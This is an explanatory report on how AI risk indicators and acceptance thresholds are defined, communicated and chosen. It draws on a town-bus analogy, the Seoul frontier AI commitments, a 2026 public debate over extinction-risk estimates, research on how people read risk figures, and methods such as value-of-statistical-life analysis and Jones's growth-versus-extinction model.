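# Interpretable indicators for setting and communicating acceptable AI risk levels

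## What a risk indicator and an acceptance threshold are

A risk indicator is a measured or estimated quantity that shows how large a risk is. An acceptance threshold is the level of harm and likelihood that a named authority has decided to tolerate. A risk above that level requires action. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and ships have used both for decades. In artificial intelligence (AI), developers and outside testers now produce many indicators, mostly scores on tests of what a model can do, but few are linked to a stated tolerance for harm.

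Professionals define "risk" in two ways. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it more narrowly, as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives priority to the safety definition for the most advanced AI systems, where the main aim is to protect life. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also treats risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Under this definition, benefits are considered later, when deciding how much risk to tolerate.

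### A bus on a hill

Suppose a town runs a bus down a steep hill 10,000 times a year (the numbers are invented). The harm is a brake failure that kills passengers. The town's engineer estimates from test data and the records of similar buses that this will happen once in 20 million descents. The descent is the exposure base, the unit over which she counts the risk. The same risk is one in 2,000 per year.

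The council then decides to tolerate one fatal failure in 1,000 years of service, or one in ten million descents. This limit is its acceptance threshold, and inspecting the brakes could not have determined it. The council could have chosen a stricter limit and bought a new bus, or a looser one and spent the money on repairing the library roof. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a "risk threshold"; other writers call it a risk limit, a tolerability limit or a risk tolerance.

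Mechanics cannot observe a one-in-ten-million probability of harm by inspecting a bus, so they measure the thickness of its brake pads. Thickness is a surrogate indicator because it is easier to measure than harm and a model of how worn pads fail links the two. Suppose the model predicts that the likelihood of harm reaches the tolerated level when the pads are 3 millimetres thick. The council orders the bus off the road at 4 millimetres, leaving a 1-millimetre margin for errors in the model. Four millimetres is the indicator threshold, the value that triggers action. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same kind of safety margin for AI because estimates of both the risk and the safeguards are uncertain.

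A town without such a model could still write a rule about what a vehicle can do, such as requiring a second braking system on any bus that can exceed 60 kilometres an hour. AI companies' capability thresholds have this form. They are indicator thresholds that specify what a model can do, such as giving a layperson enough help to build a biological weapon, without attaching a probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues understand why companies rely on them, since testers can evaluate a capability far more easily than a risk. But a fast bus poses little danger on a flat road, and the harm from a capable model likewise depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. When Koessler and colleagues looked at how companies set these thresholds in 2024, they found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale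 harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. The computing power used to train a model is an even weaker proxy for risk, and they would use it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination.

The council may also want more than one threshold. Above 8 millimetres the bus runs normally, between 4 and 8 the mechanic checks it every week, and below 4 it stays in the depot. Ordered categories like these, with responses fixed in advance, are called risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sketches four tiers for AI, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", based on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. In its illustration, an 85 percent chance of slight harm and a 1 percent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95 percent chance of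 slight harm and a 5 percent chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable.

### Estimate, decision and measurement

People often confuse three questions in the bus example: how large the risk is, how much risk is tolerable, and what somebody measures day to day. The engineer answers the first with an estimate, which can be wrong. The council answers the second with a decision, which may be unwise or unfair but can't be refuted by a test result. The mechanic answers the third with an indicator.

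Standard risk management uses separate terms for the estimate and the decision. "Risk analysis" produces the estimate, and "risk evaluation" compares it with criteria that the organisation set beforehand. Koessler and colleagues argue for setting limits in advance because a company that sees the estimate first has an incentive to choose a limit that makes the result acceptable. They also acknowledge that a fixed limit puts pressure on the estimate instead. An engineer who knows that an estimate above one in ten million will keep the bus out of service may look harder for reasons to lower the estimate.

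AI companies sometimes set an indicator without stating how much risk they will accept. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit risk tolerance in one company's framework, only capability thresholds that implied one. The reviewers wanted the company to state the maximum risk it would accept separately from its indicators, ideally as a probability and a severity. A rule of 4 millimetres with no council decision behind it has the same defect. The mechanic can apply it, but nobody can tell whether it is too strict or too lax. Caputo and colleagues say that who sets the levels is a political question, which governments have so far left to the companies.

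### Whose risk, measured against what, and when

A single figure for the bus can still mislead because it doesn't show whether people die separately or together. Suppose the bus runs exactly at the council's limit and a crash kills half of the 40 people aboard. A commuter who rides down the hill 200 times a year then has a yearly chance of death of 200 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/2, or one in 100,000. This is her individual risk, the chance that the hazard kills a particular exposed person in a given period. If every passenger instead travelled in a separate car with the same yearly chance of dying, individual risk and the average number of deaths would stay the same, but the town would no longer risk losing 20 people in one crash. Societal risk is the chance of accidents that harm many people at once, broken down by number of victims. Engineers draw it on an F/N diagram, with the number of deaths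 (N) along the bottom and the frequency (F) up the side. Koessler and colleagues use "societal risk" more widely, for any harm to individuals, groups or society as opposed to a company's own losses.

The total risk of the bus is all the risk it brings, while its marginal risk is what it adds to a chosen baseline, such as the cars that passengers drove before. AI developers increasingly report marginal risk, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and they choose different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. The comparison is reasonable enough when the baseline stays fixed. But if each new bus may be 10 percent riskier than the one it replaces, the tenth replacement can be about 2.6 times as risky as the original without any purchase breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect across the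 AI industry.

Indicators also differ in whether they change before or after harm occurs. Pad thickness gives warning before a crash, while the accident register counts crashes afterwards. For rare harms, the register is close to useless. If the bus were ten times as dangerous as the council allows, with a fatal failure once in 100 years, the town would still have about a 90 percent chance of a decade without one. The rarer the harm, the more the risk estimate depends on the surrogate and on the model linking it to the harm.

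Some AI risks may allow a mixture of the two. Caputo and colleagues expect AI-assisted cyberattacks to break weakly defended systems before hardened ones, so existing incident reports would show small harms before large ones. There can be no incident records for human extinction, so any indicator for it has to give warning in advance.

### From harm to publication

These pieces form a chain of five links, shown in order below. The AI column adapts an example from Koessler and colleagues, who do not specify the amounts.

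| Link | Town bus | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Brake failure kills passengers | Criminals use the model to cause a given amount of economic damage |
| Tolerated level | One fatal failure in 1,000 years | A maximum rise, in percentage points, in the likelihood of that damage |
| Measurable indicator | Thickness of the brake pads | Score on a test of hacking skill |
| Action | Bus leaves service at 4 millimetres | Developer adds safeguards or withholds the model |
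| Publication | Council posts the limit, the readings and its reasons | Developer or regulator publishes the limit, the results and the reasons |

Linking the tolerated level to the indicator is the hardest technical step, because somebody has to work out which test score corresponds to which likelihood of harm. Publication matters because the passengers bear the risk but the council chose the limit, so the passengers need to see both the limit and the readings before they can object to either.

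### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary commitments that cover nearly the whole chain. The UK government published them on 21 May as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more organisations had joined by February 2025. The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), applies to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it chose them, and to check whether a model had breached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.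 Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The definitions at the end of the document allow a company to define its thresholds by estimates of risk, model capabilities, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. A company can therefore keep the promise by setting a capability threshold, without ever saying what likelihood of harm it tolerates. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that capability thresholds were the most common form of acceptance criterion in frontier AI.

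The UK government announced that 27 nations had pledged at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. Raman and colleagues, who also count the European Union as a signatory, took the pledge as a sign that regulators were willing to challenge limits that companies set for themselves.

### The 10 percent controversy of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10 percent. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Researchers had exchanged estimates like Hubinger's for years,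 but now newspapers and senators were discussing them too.

Much of the confusion that followed was about what the number measured. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reported that Hubinger also said he thought the risk from present models was low and that he feared superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that he had given a personal view, not a company estimate. Anthropic's own assessment in August had used the word "low", and International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* set that passage beside his 10 percent. The two are compatible, since Anthropic's assessment describes existing models and Hubinger's figure describes systems that nobody has built yet. The summary at the head of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*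 (2026) also changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which cuts the period from ten years to about four at most.

Other well-known estimates describe different harms. Axios cited computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction alongside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no validated method supports any such estimate.

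That objection concerns the estimate, but the tolerated level was missing too, and even a perfect estimate would not have supplied it. Axios compared AI with a more familiar risk, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. Aviation has a written limit (in the United States, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, as Koessler and colleagues note), but AI had no agreed limit for the risk of extinction. Most people hardly need a threshold to call 10 percent intolerable, but they would need one to say whether 1 percent, or one in 10,000, is low enough to proceed.

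In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell reasons from an acceptable chance of nuclear meltdown of one in ten million a year to an acceptable chance of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion. If the extinction figures are also yearly, a 10 percent risk spread evenly over a decade is roughly one million to ten million times higher. Russell has no authority to impose such a limit, and in an interview with NDTV he asked governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence.

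## What makes a risk figure understandable

A limit such as Russell's, between one in 100 million and one in a billion, can guide a public decision only if people can tell it apart from a limit ten times looser. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people read such figures, mostly in medicine, climate science and official statistics. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, took their standard from earlier work by Weinstein and Sandman. By that standard, a figure succeeds if people who face a higher risk perceive a higher risk, and people who face the same risk respond in similar ways.

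### Frequencies, percentages and denominators

The best-known advice in the field is to replace probabilities with counts of people. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if her screening mammogram is positive. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21 percent answered correctly when working from probabilities, and 87 percent did after training in counts.

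Counting people can make a test result easier to understand, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1 percent of screened women have cancer, the test detects 90 percent of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9 percent of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, while about 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. So only about 1 in 11 women who test positive have cancer, though the 90 percent detection rate could be mistaken for their chance of having it. Gigerenzer calls such counts natural frequencies. They already account for how rare the disease is, so readers don't have to remember to multiply by it. The same arithmetic applies to any test for something rare, including a test meant to flag dangerous AI models.

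Medical students showed a similar gain in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. Across four diagnostic tasks, they averaged 7 percent correct when the information was given as probabilities and 45 percent when it was given as natural frequencies, so more than half their answers were still wrong even with the better format.

There is much weaker evidence that one format is easier to understand when people read a single figure, such as 1 in 5 or 20 percent, than when they have to combine several numbers. *Evidence based risk communication systematic review*, which covers 91 studies, reports that the comparison for single figures is inconclusive. A later trial, *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, tested two groups of about 120 people on summaries of medical evidence. It found no significant difference in comprehension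 between percentages and frequencies, although one group scored higher on the questions about side effects.

The evidence on denominators is firmer. To compare 1 in 250 with 1 in 400, a reader has to remember that the larger number means the smaller risk. Writing the same risks as 40 in 10,000 and 25 in 10,000 removes that step. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, a review of experiments on health numbers by Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, found strong evidence that people calculate more easily with a fixed denominator, such as 1,000, than with "1 in X". *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, by Ancker, Benda and colleagues, concludes that the "1 in X" form also changes how people feel about a risk. People tend to find "1 in 10" more worrying than "10 in 100".

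No format for a risk figure is neutral. Freeman and colleagues ran four surveys with 5,520 people in Britain in the summer of 2020, using risks of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5. People judged a risk to be higher when they saw it as a count out of 10,000 than when they saw it as a percentage. The researchers recommend leading with the percentage and adding the count for balance, but note that most of the effects they measured were small.

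Readers also need to know what a denominator counts. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, advises against the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify whose chance it is or over what period. It recommends stating instead that every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes. In this report's terms, the first version lacks an exposure base.

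### Words in place of numbers

Many organisations avoid choosing a numerical format by using words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, assigns each term a probability range. "Very likely" means more than 90 percent, "unlikely" less than 33 percent, "very unlikely" less than 10 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" less than 1 percent. These definitions are in a table that readers may not consult.

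Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Of the four groups, one had no guide to the probability words, one could open the panel's table of definitions at any time, and two saw a numerical range beside each word, either the official range or a narrower one. Without numbers in the sentence, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33 percent, more than three times the official maximum. With numbers, the median fell to 17 percent, still above that maximum. A quarter of the subjects took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent.

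The table by itself hardly helped. When volunteers gave a lowest and highest value for "very unlikely", 7.5 percent of those with the table gave a range entirely within the official definition, compared with 4.6 percent of those without it.

The same pattern appears outside Illinois. Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016) summarises a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the probability words as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. FERN's news item on the survey, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, reports that 27 percent of people read the words as intended, rising to 40 percent when the numbers appeared too. Budescu wants the panel to print a range beside every such word and to redefine the words to fit ordinary usage. New definitions that he and his colleagues derived from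 American answers matched about 40 percent of Australian and British readings, compared with 26 percent for the official definitions.

Words are also too imprecise for setting limits on catastrophes. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both one in 200 and one in 200 million, so the panel has no separate term for probabilities as low as the council's limit in the bus example. AI companies that rate a risk as "low" or "very low" use words with no agreed range.

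Vagueness about an event also affects how people interpret its probability. Budescu and colleagues found that readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a more precisely defined event, a 4-metre rise in sea level. The two events also differ in other ways, such as severity, so vagueness may not fully explain the difference. They advised defining the event precisely and using probability words only for unambiguous events.

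Professionals write and read most risk reports, and they can make these errors too, as the gynaecologists did. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* concludes from such studies that medical expertise alone does not reliably protect against misreading probabilities. The experiments described here tested members of the public, students and doctors, so applying the results to a minister or a parliamentary committee is an extrapolation. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, by Ho, Budescu and colleagues, is closer to a government setting because officials are the main readers of intelligence reports.

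### Uncertainty ranges and trust

Giving a numerical range around an estimate does little to make an agency look incompetent, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). Agencies often leave the range out because they fear it will. The paper reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that an official report put British unemployment at 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

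Across the four experiments, the numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal caveat by 0.55. The range barely changed trust in the people behind the number, and the caveat lowered it slightly. One experiment used migration figures, a divisive subject in Britain, and people with positive and negative views of immigration reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way. The team then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on the unemployment rate. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the figure any less.

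Adding the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on how uncertain readers thought the number was. More surprisingly, halving or doubling the range had no detectable effect either. Readers noticed the range but didn't judge whether it was wide, perhaps because they weren't told what counted as wide.

Last quarter's unemployment could in principle be counted, whereas a risk figure concerns the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, studied trust in both kinds of figure during the COVID-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding the range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. They then showed 2,309 people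 in Britain either the current number of daily deaths or a forecast for the coming week. Adding a range did not significantly reduce trust in either figure.

Kerr and colleagues, however, cite an earlier study in which giving a range around predicted COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists. In their own experiments, openness about uncertainty never raised trust. The case for printing a range is that it informs people with little loss of trust, but it probably won't make them trust an agency more.

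It is also unclear whether this reassurance applies to much wider ranges. One of the wider ranges that van der Bles and colleagues tested, for a fall in unemployment, ran from 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of about 13. If an expert panel put the chance of a disaster between one in a million and one in 100, a factor of 10,000, readers might reasonably conclude that the panel doesn't know how likely the disaster is.

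### Comparators and the micromort

Most people find small probabilities hard to interpret without a comparison. The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed a unit to help, the micromort, which is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The commuter in the bus example has a yearly risk of one in 100,000, or 10 micromorts. A disease that kills 0.1 percent of the people who catch it carries 1,000 micromorts per infection. The unit removes the strings of zeros and lets people add up and compare very different dangers.

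A figure in micromorts still needs an exposure base, since 10 micromorts a year and 10 micromorts a trip are very different risks. The unit also describes only individual risk. If each of the world's roughly 8 billion people bears one micromort, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. That could mean thousands of separate accidents, or a one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies at once. The micromort count is the same in both cases, which seriously limits the unit's usefulness for AI catastrophes.

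People may not welcome comparisons with unrelated risks. When Freeman and colleagues tried to give context to the risk of dying from COVID-19, participants found the chances of unrelated dangers less helpful than descriptions of other people facing the same disease, including their ages and health conditions. A comparison between unlike hazards can also look manipulative, because the person choosing it can pick a larger risk to reassure people or a smaller one to alarm them. A fairer comparison keeps the harm and the exposure base the same and changes only the size of the risk. For the town's bus, a newer bus on the same hill would be a better comparison than lightning.

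Risk ladders show several comparators at once along a vertical scale. An evenly spaced ladder squashes small risks together at the bottom. If one in ten were at the top of a one-metre ladder, one in a billion would be a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre above the bottom. A logarithmic ladder solves this by giving every tenfold step the same space, but Freeman and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether people can judge relative sizes on one, and that research on ladders in general is inconsistent. They recommend an evenly spaced scale that stops at the highest risk anyone in the audience faces. That works better for showing the risk of a disease than for a chart that has to include both car crashes and nuclear meltdowns.

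*Evidence based risk communication systematic review* found that grids of small figures, with the people affected coloured in, improve patients' understanding of risk. These grids become impractical at low probabilities, because showing a risk of one in ten million would take ten million figures.

### Colour-coded risk matrices

A risk matrix sorts hazards by likelihood and severity, and colours each cell green, amber or red. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that these matrices can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose a town uses a two-by-two matrix that rates likelihood as high if it exceeds 50 percent a year, and severity as high if more than 50 people would be hurt. A hazard is green if both ratings are low, amber if one is high and red if both are high.

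| Hazard (invented) | Chance in a year | People injured | Colour | Average injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge ices over | 40% | 35 | Green | 14 |
| Firework goes astray | 70% | 5 | Amber | 3.5 |
| Park bench collapses | 1% | 1 | Green | 0.01 |

A council working from the colours would deal with the fireworks first, although the footbridge injures four times as many people on average. It would also treat the footbridge and the bench as equals, although the footbridge is 1,400 times worse. This happens because a cell shows only which band a hazard falls in, not where in the band it lies. The footbridge is near the top of both low bands, and the fireworks are near the bottom of one.

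Cox's more damaging finding applies where common accidents tend to be mild and severe ones rare, as is often the case. Suppose that for every hazard in town, the percentage chance and the number injured add up to 75, as they do for the footbridge and the firework. Every amber hazard then causes fewer injuries on average than every green one, so the council would set better priorities by choosing at random.

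A council can reasonably rank hazards by something other than average injuries, and it might well fear one large accident more than many small ones. But it should make that choice openly, and here the choice is an accidental result of where the cell boundaries fall. Adding rows and columns reduces the errors but doesn't remove them.

Risk matrices remain in use because a committee can fill one in during an afternoon without precise estimates, the result fits on a page, and the exercise makes people discuss likelihood and severity separately. A rough sorting may be the best option when nobody has numbers, but if someone does, multiplying likelihood by severity takes less time than arguing about colours. The AI risk tiers sketched at the Oxford meeting also combine likelihood and severity, and they would have the same problem if regulators drew the boundaries as a coarse grid.

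### Understanding a risk and being moved by it

A message's clarity does not determine whether it moves people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to press for AI regulation, looked in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* for the messages most likely to persuade people to do so.

An October 2025 survey of 1,063 people in the United States compared 18 short messages on six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (chiefly human extinction). In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly selected messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did well, and their scores differed little from one another. Existential risk came last overall, and ranked fourth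 even among people aged 18 to 24, who were the most receptive to it.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience, though they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms for AI. The method also yields only relative scores, so it can show that messages about jobs scored higher than messages about extinction, but not how many people would have signed anything. The survey predates the controversy of September 2026, which put extinction estimates in front of a far larger audience.

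None of the 15 questions tested whether people understood a risk or could say how large it was, so the result is no reason to leave extinction out of a published risk report or to rank job losses above it. A campaigner may sensibly choose the message that moves people, but a regulator reporting on a risk has a duty to let readers decide for themselves how large it is, including that it is small. Even in health, where researchers have run far more experiments, Ancker and colleagues judge the evidence that number formats change perceptions to be far stronger than the evidence that they change behaviour.

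### One risk written four ways

Suppose engineers report that a dam above the town has "a 1 percent chance of failing over 25 years", and that a failure would kill everyone in the valley below. We can convert this to a yearly rate if we assume that the chance *p* is the same every year. The dam survives 25 years with probability (1 − *p*)²⁵, which must equal 0.99, so *p* = 1 − 0.99^(1/25), or about 0.04 percent a year. Dividing 1 percent by 25 gives almost the same answer, but this shortcut is inaccurate for large risks. A 50 percent chance over 25 years is about 2.7 percent a year, while division gives 2 percent.

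| Version | Wording | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A 1 percent chance over 25 years | Whether the danger comes early, late or evenly |
| Annual rate | 0.04 percent a year, or about 1 in 2,500 | How the risk builds up for people who stay |
| Frequency | Of 10,000 such dams, about 100 would fail within 25 years | That the town has only one dam, and that engineers must decide which others resemble it |
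| Comparison | For someone living in the valley, 40 times the bus commuter's yearly risk of death | That the valley's residents would all die together |

The annual rate is most misleading when a danger is growing. If the dam is ageing and its yearly chance of failure doubles every five years, the total over 25 years can still be 1 percent. But about half of that risk falls in the last five years, when the yearly chance is roughly 1 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 15,500 at the start. A published figure of "1 in 2,500 a year" would overstate the risk for the first decade and greatly understate it for the last few years.

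The frequency version is the easiest to picture, but it is also the hardest to justify for a new technology. Engineers estimating a dam's risk can point to other dams as evidence. For an event that has never happened, the 10,000 cases are imagined, and counting them makes the estimate seem better supported than it is. No single version is sufficient, and a published figure needs to include at least the period, the yearly rate and whether the danger is changing.

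### Five tests for an indicator

The experiments and the dam example suggest five questions to put to any published risk indicator.

1. Does it name a harm? "Dam failure that kills residents" passes and "dam risk" does not. Readers of the IPCC's sentences disagreed about probabilities partly because they could picture different events.

2. Does it state its exposure base? A chance per year, per trip or per person exposed can differ by factors of thousands, and a bare percentage leaves the reader to choose one.

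3. Does it offer a fair comparator? The comparison should involve a similar harm over the same exposure base. A sudden disaster that kills thousands needs a comparator that also shows societal risk, which rules out micromorts alone.

4. Does it show uncertainty? A numerical range costs little trust, while a vague caveat costs more and tells people less. Because readers do not judge the width of a range unaided, the publisher should also say whether it is wide enough to change the decision.

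5. Does it say what follows when it changes? The experiments above did not examine this, and the reason for asking is practical. At 4 millimetres of brake pad the bus leaves service, so a passenger who knows nothing about brakes can still use the reading. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, propose something close to it for AI, asking that a summary score come with "good" and "bad" values and suggestions for improvement. They also describe a New York City law on hiring software that requires employers to publish an independent audit for bias but sets no score that a system has to reach. An applicant can look up the number and still not know whether it should have stopped the employer from using the software.

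## How an acceptance threshold is chosen

New York's hiring law requires a score but sets no limit on it, and someone has to choose a limit before the score can be used to stop anything. The limit can be based on the risk people already tolerate, the risk they say they want, a comparison of costs and benefits, or the safety of existing systems. Nuclear regulators in the United States instead set their limit as a small share of the risk that people already bear from other causes.

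### Reading tolerance from accident statistics

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using people's behaviour to infer how much risk they tolerate. He assumed that society had found by trial and error a roughly right balance between the risks and benefits of cars, aircraft and electricity. If so, accident statistics would show how much risk people accept for a given benefit. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference.

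For each activity, Starr estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure and the benefit in dollars. He measured the benefit of a chosen activity, such as skiing, by what people spent on it, and the benefit of an imposed activity by what it added to their income. For the same benefit, people seemed to tolerate about 1,000 times as much risk when they had chosen the activity. Tolerated risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

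Starr used the method to judge nuclear power. He counted about four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and used that figure as the standard for a nuclear station. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) quotes the explicit limits he later proposed. The upper bound was a one in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, which Starr considered comparable to the accepted risks of everyday life. The design target was one in 100 million, about a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards. The quoted passage also gives the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is ten times higher. The risk to the commuter on the town bus, one in 100,000, falls between the upper bound and the target.

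The weak point is inferring what people accept from what they endure. A family living beside a coal-fired power station in 1969 had little say in where the station was built and probably knew little about what the smoke did to their lungs, so their staying there is poor evidence that they thought the trade-off was fair.

The result also depends on how the analyst counts hours. Starr counted a skier's risk over the hours spent skiing, but he spread the risk of natural disasters over every hour of the year. Suppose the bus commuter's 200 rides take six minutes each, or 20 hours a year. Her risk from riding the bus is then 438 times higher when averaged over those 20 hours than when averaged over the whole year. That difference could account for much of a 1,000-fold gap between two kinds of activity.

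A new technology has no accident record. Starr could use the record of conventional power stations for nuclear ones because both make electricity. Someone setting a limit for a general-purpose AI model would first have to decide which older technology the model resembles.

### Asking people what they would accept

In *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's results, Otway and Cohen (1975) name surveys as the other way to find out which risks a society prefers. For a 1978 study, *How safe is safe enough*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. Participants judged the risk, the benefit and the acceptable level of risk for each of 30 activities and technologies.

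Participants generally thought current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that people have accepted current levels. They also saw little systematic relation between an activity's existing risk and its benefit, although Starr had found in the statistics that risk rose steeply with benefit. Their judgments of acceptable risk were closer to Starr's findings, because they allowed more risk where they saw more benefit.

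Later research in the same tradition found that the public's judgements also reflect dread, lack of control and unfair distribution of risks and benefits. This helps explain why people object to hazards that kill few of them. But a dread rating is hard to turn into a limit that an engineer can design to.

Seventy-six members of one civic organisation cannot represent a country, but a larger sample would solve only part of the problem, because people answering a survey can ask for more safety without giving anything up for it. Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed the psychology, sociology and political science of risk perception in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* and doubted that analysts could identify a socially acceptable threshold.

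### Putting a price on small risks

Cost-benefit analysis takes into account what people would pay to reduce a risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay to reduce small risks, not the price they would put on a particular person's life. Economists often estimate it from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs, so the method shares some of the problems of revealed preference.

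The town council could use the figure of $10 million a life to decide whether to replace its bus. The engineer expected one fatal brake failure in 2,000 years, which would kill 20 people, so the risk costs 20 × $10 million ÷ 2,000, or $100,000 a year. A replacement bus that removed the risk would be worth buying if it added less than $100,000 a year to the town's costs. If it added more, the council would keep the old bus and tolerate the risk. The acceptance threshold is the risk that remains when the next improvement costs more than the harm it would prevent.

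This method works tolerably well for brakes. It is less reliable when one group gains and another bears the risk, because richer people can pay more for safety and the calculation can then favour putting hazards near poorer people. It fails for very large risks, because what people will pay to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death is a poor guide to what they would demand for accepting a one-in-three chance.

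### Jones's model of growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones extended this reasoning to a technology that could make everyone rich or kill everyone, asking how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. A journal published a version of the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

In his first model, advanced AI raises consumption per person by a rate *g* for every year that society uses it, and each year of use also carries a probability δ of ending humanity. Society should keep using the AI as long as

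δ × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. Jones estimates *v* for the United States by dividing a $10 million statistical life by 40 remaining years. That makes $250,000 a year, about six times average consumption of $40,000.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and each percentage point of annual extinction risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the 6 percent loss is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should use the AI. If the risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and society should never use it. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

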